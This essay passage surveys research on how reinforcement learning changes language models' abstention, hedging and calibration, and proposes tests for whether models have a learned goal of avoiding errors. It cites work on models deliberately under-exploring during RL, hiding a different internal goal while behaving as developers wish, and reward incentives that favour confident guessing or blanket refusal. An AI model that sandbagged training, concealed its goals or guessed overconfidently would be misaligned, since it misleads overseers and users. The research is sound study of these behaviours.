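The same algorithm trained three of the models to refuse either rarely or most of the time, depending on the reward and the training questions. The smallest model barely learned to refuse word problems until unanswerable questions made up 30% of its training data. It probably produced "I don't know" so rarely that training had little to reinforce.

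Some of the lost accuracy may result from a rational response to this reward. Suppose a share *u* of the problems is unanswerable, the model can't distinguish them from the rest, and it has a chance *p* of solving an answerable one. Refusing then earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)·*p*, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below *u*/(1 − *u*). That threshold is 11% when a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, 43% at three-tenths, and 100% at half. In practice a model can recognise some unanswerable problems, which makes refusing every problem less advantageous.

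Shi and colleagues found that training on maths also raised refusals on factual questions, and they conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were maths problems, so the tests don't show whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many that it could answer.

A broader test supports the same conclusion for ordinary reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so it covers hedging too. A language model judged the responses, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

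AbstentionBench reports that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because it comes from two models that learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. Better evidence of RL's effect comes from the paper's comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most types of question, and RLVR then reduced it. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

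The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Causal tests are needed to determine whether models ever act on such information, but in these cases it did not stop them from giving answers that were probably wrong.

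When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of the model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning models and others. The models could therefore still abstain, but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

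### What the grading pays for

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading. Of the influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

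In GRPO, this incentive acts only on questions the model sometimes gets right. If one response in a group of eight is correct, the other seven each have an advantage of −0.38, whether they are wrong answers or admissions of ignorance. Any pressure to answer unanswerable questions must therefore spread from answerable ones, as narrowing did in Song and colleagues' experiments. It did spread this way in Shi and colleagues' ordinary RL runs, where the training data contained no deliberately unanswerable questions.

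Penalising wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice when a model is unsure. Vempala (2025), in a talk on the same work, suggested scores of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* − (1 − *p*)·*c* on average, so it beats abstaining only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, and more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3. RL with this reward would favour the selective abstention that the avoidance explanation describes.

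Damani and colleagues kept the reward for correctness but made the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum of *p*² when *q* = *p*. A model with a 40% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.16 if it says "40%" and −0.2 if it claims certainty. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

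With this reward, accuracy on the training task was 62.1%, close to ordinary RL's 63.0%, but calibration error fell to 0.03. On the other datasets, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary RL. The model still learns to guess and state the risk of being wrong instead of abstaining, because an honest guess earns *p*² and an "I don't know" with zero confidence earns nothing.

The penalty has to be bounded for this to work. With a logarithmic penalty, the model would earn more by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0, than by choosing an answer with a 50% chance of being right, which earns −0.19 at best.

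Entropy collapse can keep such training from teaching a model to express doubt. A model that almost always says "95%" hardly ever samples "40%", so the reward has few chances to reinforce it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this lack of exploration as a cause of persistent overconfidence and proposes fine-tuning the model before RL to state a wider range of confidence levels.

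*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct responses for agreeing with the rest of their group and wrong responses for disagreeing. This encourages varied answers to the questions the model gets wrong, so a user can detect uncertainty by sampling several times instead of relying on stated confidence.

RLHF's effect on hedging depends on how the reward model scores it. *Relying on the Unreliable* scored different wordings with a public reward model from OpenAssistant. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and statements with words of doubt −1.86. At the KL-regularised optimum with *β* = 1, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful wording would multiply the odds in favour of the plain version by about 360.

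This penalty differs from typicality bias because it applies to doubt even when hedged wording is common. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and others that reward models have a related bias towards confident responses, whether or not they are correct. But Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, so preference training doesn't always suppress hedging. Different raters, or different instructions to them, could make hedging more common.

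### Likely text and cautious text

Entropy collapse predicts conservative outputs only in the sense that the model stays with what it already rated likely. If "conservative" means cautious, the prediction is mostly the opposite of what happens, because reasoning models hedge and abstain less after RLVR and state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. A model that gives the same firm answer every time to an unanswerable question has stopped producing unlikely outputs but still makes the errors it rated likely.

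Heavy hedging in a chat model must therefore start with something other than entropy collapse. In Tülu 3, abstention increased mostly during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment it increased when the reward function gave credit for it.

These experiments don't show what the model learned in such cases. It may have learned to refuse a recognisable type of question, or to estimate its chance of being wrong and weigh that against the penalty for an error. The two would lead to different behaviour if the penalty changed and the questions stayed the same.

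## What would count as a learned goal of avoiding low-confidence outputs?

There are at least three reasons a model can stop giving answers it rates as probably wrong. RL may have narrowed its outputs on every question, removing these answers along with some good ones. The model may have learned a rule such as "if unsure, hedge", which it follows whether or not hedging helps. Or it may have a goal of avoiding errors, in which case it uses whatever means are available and stops when errors no longer matter. On ordinary questions with fixed scoring, all three can produce the same replies.

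### When is it right to speak of a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict many of its moves without reading its code. By this standard, a model has the goal of avoiding errors if assuming it has that goal predicts its replies better than simpler assumptions do.

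However, treating a system as if it had a goal can predict its behaviour by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves like something that aims to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

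Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going left would become the better choice. The mouse is moving to get the cheese if it switches to going left once it learns about the change, and only out of habit if it keeps going right.

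The same method can distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it was pursuing its position only to get cheese. Similarly, a language model that avoids errors only to protect its score should stop avoiding them once errors no longer affect the score.

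By this criterion, a trained policy generally isn't an agent by itself. A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold rooms, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to RL. The training process adapts to new consequences, but the trained policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

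This affects how to interpret experiments that retrain a model. When Shi and colleagues rewarded refusals, their models refused far more unanswerable questions. This result confirms that training responds to rewards, but it doesn't show that a trained model would respond if the consequences changed again. "If unsure, hedge" could be a fixed response that training fitted to the consequences at the time.

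Researchers can use a prompt to tell a language model that the consequences have changed, which they can't do with most RL policies. This lets them apply the causal criterion without retraining the model.

### Can low entropy pass for a goal?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation starts with a guess about the system's goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value. For each average utility a policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents pursuing the same goal at different levels of competence, with no other assumptions about their behaviour. MEG is how much better the most predictive of these policies predicts the system's actual behaviour than a uniform guess does.

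For a single decision among *n* options, the candidate policies have the form *q*(*a*) ∝ exp(*β*·*U*(*a*)), where *U* is the utility and *β* sets the level of competence. The score is:

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *q*(*a*) + log *n*]

The average is over the system's actual choices. In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting *β* is log 2, which gives a predicted rate of exactly 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure depends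 on how well the utility function predicts behaviour, not on whether the system seeks or avoids high utility.

Entropy collapse can raise this score by itself if the utility function is allowed to range over the model's own outputs. For any policy *π*, one can set the utility of each output to log *π*(*a*). With *β* = 1 the prediction then matches the policy exactly, and the score becomes:

MEG = log *n* − *H*

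Lower entropy therefore means a higher score, whatever caused the entropy to fall. If sharpening changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.10. The supposed goal is only to produce whatever outputs the model produces. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the utility function is flexible enough. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful.

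The problem mostly disappears when the utility depends on what follows from an output. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and can tell the two kinds apart. A correct answer has utility 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, so answering has an expected utility of 0.8 on the easy questions and −0.4 on the hard ones. A model that answers only the easy questions scores 0.69. One that answers everything scores 0.05, as does one that always abstains. All three have zero entropy in their choice between answering and abstaining, so their scores differ only because of how well their choices fit the utilities.

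Even this version needs a set of questions that aren't all hard. If they were, always abstaining would be the best policy, and a model that abstained out of habit alone would score the full 0.69.

Doing well on an easy test is weak evidence of a goal, because many policies can do well on it. In an experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for walking across a small grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff, and scored how goal-directed it was with respect to the reward. The score fell from 37.8 when the goal area was one square to 16.8 when it was three, although the policy was optimal in both cases. Similarly, doing well on a test that any cautious model does well on would be weak evidence that a model is trying to avoid errors.

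MEG also depends on the situations in which one observes the system. A utility function may predict behaviour well in those situations only because it correlates with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, could expose such false goals, but they leave this to future work.

### Separating effort from ability

A model that gives wrong answers may be trying to avoid them and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

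GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, and the model is able to reach 16.2 cm but reaches 15.9 cm, its score is 0.75.

The difficult part is estimating the best result a model's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues gave models toy-block tasks that could be broken down into subtasks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. They first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height as a separate task. Then they simulated a model that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They used the simulated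 towers as their estimate of the best result.

In tests in spring 2025, most of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what it could have achieved.

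Measuring again is an easy way to reduce the risk of a mistake, so a model that pursued accuracy by every available means would have done it. But the models may have had other goals, or habits, that favoured short replies. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursue the goal stated in the prompt, so a low score is weak evidence about any goals a model acquired in training.

To apply their formula to abstention, one first tests how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example with easy and hard questions, answering or abstaining at random earns 0.1 points per question, and the best policy earns 0.4. Always answering earns 0.2 points, for a score of 0.33, and always abstaining scores −0.33. If the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 3, the score for always answering drops to −0.5 and the score for always abstaining rises to 0.5, although neither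 model behaves differently. Under a heavy penalty, a model that had collapsed onto "I don't know" would therefore look fairly goal-directed. Only a model that answers the easy questions and abstains on the hard ones scores 1 under both penalties.

Persistence is another poor guide to whether a model has a goal. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took before stopping, as psychologists do with people who can quit a task at any time. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which raised the count. A low-entropy policy is especially likely to repeat itself, so it could score high on persistence without pursuing a goal.

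### Does a reward become the model's goal?

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a model's goal can't simply be inferred from its reward. In his view, reward changes a policy by making some actions more likely in some situations, but the policy need not aim at reward. A model penalised for errors during training therefore may not have a goal of avoiding penalties.

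Turner imagines a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Before each reward, the robot recognises rubbish, picks it up and finds the bin, so training strengthens these steps. Later the robot may learn that a button produces the reward. It still has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened any tendency to seek the reward itself. If the room has blue walls, the robot also sees blue walls when it puts rubbish away, but nobody expects it to end up wanting them.

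The usual objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal of a maze is also the only red object in it, selecting for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making them care mainly about doing so.

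The same argument applies to abstention. Suppose a developer penalises errors and rewards saying "I don't know" to questions with missing information. A model could earn that reward by refusing questions that look incomplete, by hedging whenever its confidence is low, or by weighing the expected loss each time. If these three policies give the same replies in training, they earn the same reward, so the developer may get a model that refuses questions that look incomplete when they wanted one that weighs the expected loss.

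The main reply to Turner is that language models, unlike the robot, have already read about rewards, exams and penalties before RL begins. If a model sometimes reasons that a wrong answer would lose points and therefore abstains, RL can reinforce that reasoning along with the abstention. Turner acknowledges in his essay that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he hadn't analysed. Critics also point out that his argument is about methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, and that a system which plans by predicting its future reward could well aim at reward. This second criticism applies less to the training methods behind most of the entropy curves, because GRPO belongs to the same family as PPO.

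The reply shows that a model can learn such a goal, and Turner's argument shows that it doesn't do so automatically. Neither shows which models have the goal, so that has to be tested.

### Changing the penalty

The scoring scheme that Vempala suggested as a remedy for guessing is also a good test for a learned goal of avoiding low-confidence outputs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses *c* points, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). An experimenter can vary *c* in the prompt and keep the questions the same, so that only the penalty for an error changes.

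The table compares three models on 100 invented questions, split into five groups of 20. A model's chance of being right is 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the group. The table gives the number of questions each model answers, with its expected total score in brackets. The narrowed model's most likely reply was always an answer. The rule-following model hedges whenever its confidence is below 50%. The goal-directed model tries to maximise its score.

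| Penalty *c* | Threshold | Narrowed model | Rule-following model | Goal-directed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 (59) | 60 (47) | 100 (59) |
| 1 | 50% | 100 (18) | 60 (34) | 60 (34) |
| 3 | 75% | 100 (−64) | 60 (8) | 40 (20) |
| 9 | 90% | 100 (−310) | 60 (−70) | 20 (10) |

The goal gives the same results as the rule at *c* = 1 and the same results as narrowing at *c* = 0, so a test at either penalty alone couldn't identify it. Only a change in the number of questions answered as *c* varies identifies the goal. The narrowed model could also have collapsed onto "I don't know" for some questions and so answer fewer than 100, but that number still wouldn't change with *c*.

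Which questions the model stops answering also matters. When *c* rises from 1 to 3, a goal-directed model should stop answering questions it has a 60% chance of getting right and keep answering those with an 80% or 95% chance. If it drops questions from every group equally, mentioning a penalty has probably just made it more likely to abstain in general. To check this, the experimenter needs to estimate the model's chance of being right on each question, which they can do by asking it many times without mentioning a penalty or allowing the model to abstain.

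If an overconfident model assigns a 90% chance of being right to questions it gets right only 60% of the time, it will keep answering them at *c* = 3 and lose points. It should still answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, so the direction of the change is better evidence than the exact threshold, which also depends on calibration and on whether the model can do the arithmetic.

A model might instead have learned to react to large negative numbers. Multiplying every payoff by ten tests whether it has learned this reaction or a goal. A scheme that gives +10 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −30 for a wrong answer has the same 75% confidence threshold as one that gives +1, 0 and −3, so a model that maximises its expected score should answer the same questions under both. A model that abstains more under the larger numbers is reacting to the size of the penalty.

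### Obeying an instruction

The most serious confound is that developers train chat models to do what the prompt asks. If a prompt explains the scoring and asks for the highest score, a model that follows instructions well will move its threshold with *c*. It then has a goal during the conversation by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, because it adapts to the consequences. But the prompt supplied that goal, and the same model might follow an instruction to guess recklessly equally well. The claim about learned avoidance is that RL gave the model a goal it pursues without being told to.

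One way to reduce the confound is to leave out the request to maximise the score. Showing the model its points after each question and letting it work out the penalty is a weaker hint. If the model then becomes more selective, it is not following an explicit instruction, but it may still have guessed what the user wants.

A more informative test puts the instruction in conflict with the supposed goal. The prompt could say that abstaining loses a point and errors lose nothing. A model that simply obeys will answer every question, while one with its own aversion to errors should still abstain on some, even though this lowers its score. A rule such as "if unsure, hedge" would produce the same reluctance, so abstaining would be evidence of a goal only if the model had also moved its threshold when the penalty changed. Even then, obedience combined with a trained habit of honesty could explain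 both results.

The experimenter could also tell the model about harm outside the scoring, for example by asking the same factual questions with a note that a wrong answer will ruin someone's experiment, or that nobody will use the answer. A model with a goal of avoiding harmful errors should be more cautious in the first case. Medical and legal questions are unsuitable for this comparison because a model may have learned to hedge whenever a question sounds medical or legal.

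### Four further tests

Raising the sampling temperature, as Kadavath and colleagues did, can show whether RL has sharpened all of a model's probabilities in the same way. The experimenter can find the temperature that best restores the pre-RL probabilities on easy questions, then try it on hard ones. If it fails to restore them there, the effect of training depends on the question, as it would if the model had learned either a rule or a goal.

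If doubtful answers return at a high temperature, that doesn't show which explanation is correct. A model that abstains to avoid an error also does so by giving "I don't know" a high probability. If that probability is 99% and one answer has the remaining 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the answer's probability to 9%, whatever the reason for the abstention. In long replies, high temperatures also introduce random errors unrelated to the model's original alternatives.

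Comparing the model's probabilities before and after RL is more precise. Uniform sharpening multiplies the log-odds between any two outputs by the same factor, so the most probable output becomes more probable. The most informative questions are therefore those where the model rates its most probable answer as false. For example, the model that names "Sydney" as Australia's capital with 90% probability rates that answer as only 20% likely to be true. If "Canberra" has 8% and "I don't know" 2%, sharpening by a factor of 1.5 would raise "Sydney" to 97%, whereas a model that avoided probable errors should give "Sydney" a lower probability than before.

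RL directly penalises wrong answers to its training questions, so "Sydney" could become less likely on those questions without the model having learned any rule or goal. The comparison therefore needs questions that were absent from training and don't closely resemble the training questions. It also needs the checkpoint from just before RL, because a comparison with the original pretrained model would include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which were large in Olmo 3.

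The clearest difference between a goal and a rule is that a model with a goal will switch to a new means to the same end when it works better, and this can be tested by offering one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, abstaining earns 0, and the model can look up the correct answer for a 0.3-point deduction. Looking it up then earns 0.7. Answering from memory earns 4*p* − 3 on average, which is better only when *p* is above 92.5%, and abstaining is never the best choice. A goal-directed model should therefore stop saying "I don't know" as soon as the lookup becomes available. If the deduction rises to 1.2 points, it should go back to abstaining whenever its confidence is below 75%. A model with only the rule "if unsure, hedge" would hedge in both cases.

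Many models have learned to search when they are unsure, so searching may be another learned rule rather than evidence of a goal. A better test offers the model an unfamiliar way to reduce errors, such as giving a range instead of a precise answer in exchange for a stated penalty. But a model may fail this test because it doesn't understand the option, so the experimenter should check separately that the model can use it, as Everitt and colleagues did with their subtasks.

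Testing the checkpoints before and after RL shows whether RL taught the behaviour. If the earlier checkpoint already adjusts its confidence threshold to the penalty, the ability came from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. If only the later one does, RL may have given the model a goal, or it may have improved the model's arithmetic, instruction-following or ability to recognise its own errors. Measuring these abilities in both checkpoints would show how much of the change those improvements could explain.

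Behaviour alone may not settle the matter, even when all these results agree. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model with a different internal goal can behave as its developers want when this is useful to it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, raise the possibility that a model could deliberately under-explore during RL, which would look like entropy collapse from outside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. For error avoidance, researchers would look for an internal estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. They would also need to show that this estimate affects whether the model answers, since a model can carry such information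 without using it.

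## Do language models act on their own confidence?

At least some language models act on their own confidence when a prompt encourages them to abstain. The strongest evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which a team from Google DeepMind and Princeton published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Four models abstained more often on questions where they had been less confident. When the team lowered one model's confidence by altering its internal activity, it abstained more. Entropy collapse that pushed every reply towards an answer, or every one towards "I don't know", wouldn't make abstention depend on confidence in this way.

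### Measuring confidence first

The team tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Each question had four possible answers, one of them correct, and the prompt asked for a single digit. In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer.

This phase gave two measures of confidence. Computed confidence is the probability the model gave its chosen option, after a temperature correction fitted on 1,000 other questions. The raw probabilities were much too extreme, and the best temperature was between 4.1 and 5.1 for three of the models and 29.3 for DeepSeek. To get stated confidence, the team showed each model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

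Confidence needs to be measured before the model is offered an option to abstain, because that option takes probability away from the answers. Otherwise, the measurement would already reflect the decision it was supposed to predict.

### Abstaining when free to do so

In the second phase, the models got the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In the table, accuracy when answering is the share of given answers that were right. The last column shows the computed confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. All figures are percentages.

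| Model | Accuracy, no abstaining | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 38 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 43.8 | 71.4 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 69.1 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 74 |

The paper's accuracies of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen don't match its own counts of right and wrong answers. Its 77% threshold for GPT-4o is also doubtful, since the coefficients for the model that uses confidence alone imply 56%.

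The same instruction produced very different degrees of caution. If a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0, DeepSeek's threshold would suit a penalty of 2.9 points per error, while Gemma's would suit a penalty of 0.6. The shift from abstaining to answering was also gradual. With confidence 10 percentage points above its threshold, DeepSeek would still abstain 37% of the time.

For GPT-4o, raising computed confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of any other factor tested (the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text). Still, predicting abstention from confidence alone improved log-likelihood by only 11% over assuming the same abstention rate for every question, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

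The models were also not very good at choosing which questions to abstain on. GPT-4o got 363 questions wrong in the first phase and abstained on 566 in the second, enough to have avoided every error. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right. Across the four models, the gap between these two rates was 6 to 14 percentage points.

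The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain readily when told to be careful, which not every model does.

### Could the options simply be competing?

A model could abstain more at low confidence without assessing itself. Suppose it picks the option with the highest weight, abstaining always has a weight of 0.5, and the four possible answers share a weight of 1. The model would answer if the answers had weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, but abstain if they had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. It would abstain whenever its confidence was below 50%, even though it had never estimated its chance of being wrong.

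Entropy collapse would preserve this pattern, because sharpening a distribution doesn't change which option is most probable. A model that abstained selectively before the collapse can therefore still do so afterward.

Two of the study's findings count against competition as a full explanation. First, in all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention even after the team accounted for computed confidence. Adding stated confidence improved the fit by 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points when the models were free to abstain. If only the probabilities of the four answers mattered, a rating from a separate prompt should not improve the prediction once those probabilities are known, except by making up for errors in measuring them.

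The other finding addresses that exception more directly. The team recorded Gemma's internal activity in the first phase, just before it answered and before it had the option to abstain. This activity predicted which questions Gemma would later abstain on, even after the team controlled for the probabilities of all four answers and both measures of confidence. The prediction scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

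So something other than the spread of the answers affects abstention, and an explanation based only on output probabilities is incomplete. But the extra information doesn't seem to be knowledge of which answers are right. The team trained a probe to detect correct answers from the same activity, and what it found beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention at chance level (0.51). The extra information could still concern the type of question, because the summary of topic and wording that the team used as a control captured only 23% of the variation in its numerical representations of the questions.

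### Changing confidence inside the network

In the third phase, the team used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it processes a prompt. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was free to abstain. For 25 of them, the probability of the best answer was far above that of abstaining, and for the other 25 the margin was small. The team used the difference in average activity between the two groups as the "high-confidence" pattern and its reverse as the "low-confidence" pattern.

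Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering reduced it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the model was answering more questions it knew less well.

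A mediation analysis then attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the best answer, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The team concludes that steering worked mainly through confidence and left the decision policy largely unchanged.

The 67.1% figure is less informative than it seems. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The analysis measures confidence by the change in the gap between these probabilities, so the confidence pathway was almost certain to account for much of the effect.

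The steering pattern may have directly changed Gemma's tendency to abstain, as well as changing it through confidence. The two groups of questions used to derive the pattern differed in both Gemma's average confidence in its answer (64% and 29%) and its average probability of abstaining (12% and 27%).

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up study, avoids part of this problem by taking the steering patterns from activity recorded before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. It derived one pattern in Gemma 4 31B from the contrast between high and low stated confidence, then removed the part shared with computed confidence. Steering towards low stated confidence still increased abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering.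 This is better evidence that a signal related to confidence influences the decision to abstain, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

### Giving the model a threshold

In its last phase, *Causal Evidence* prompted the models to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that estimate was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, they were to request advice from an all-knowing model. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

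All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they abstained on. For GPT-4o, the standardised effects were almost equal, at 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold.

None of the models applied the threshold precisely. With a computed confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction would answer at every threshold below 80% and abstain at every threshold above it. Instead, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. DeepSeek came closest to 80% but switched very gradually. At 80% confidence, the fitted curve predicts that it abstains 13% of the time when the threshold is 0% and only 65% of the time when the threshold is 100%.

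Gemma's ability to follow a threshold depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no reliable effect. The team then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not an outlier.

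### What does stated confidence track?

Kumaran's follow-up found that models' stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted errors. If models used this confidence to avoid errors, it should predict errors at least as well as abstention. The study tested eight set-ups, four of them reasoning models. The models answered questions and rated their confidence before they knew they could abstain. They then saw their answers again and decided whether to give each one to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

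Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with a score 0.16 higher on average. Computed confidence predicted both about equally well. The gap for stated confidence was just as large in reasoning models. It also remained with a neutral prompt that left out the "safe than sorry" call for caution, although the models abstained less.

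In the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that computed confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median score of 0.64) but no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (0.49). A model that abstains partly on this basis withholds answers without avoiding more errors.

In Gemma 4, activity recorded just after the model answered and before it saw the second prompt predicted its later decision with a score of 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

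That readiness could be a trained style. The rating and the decision both require the model to judge the same piece of text, so a habit of endorsing some kinds of answer and doubting others would affect both. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva found two other biases that are also unrelated to whether the answer is right. Models' confidence in an answer is inflated when it was their first choice, and they give too much weight to advice that contradicts it.

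This is weak evidence against a goal of avoiding errors, because a model could have that goal and still estimate its own mistakes poorly. In every combination of model and question set that Kumaran tested, the model did abstain more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Handing the question to someone else

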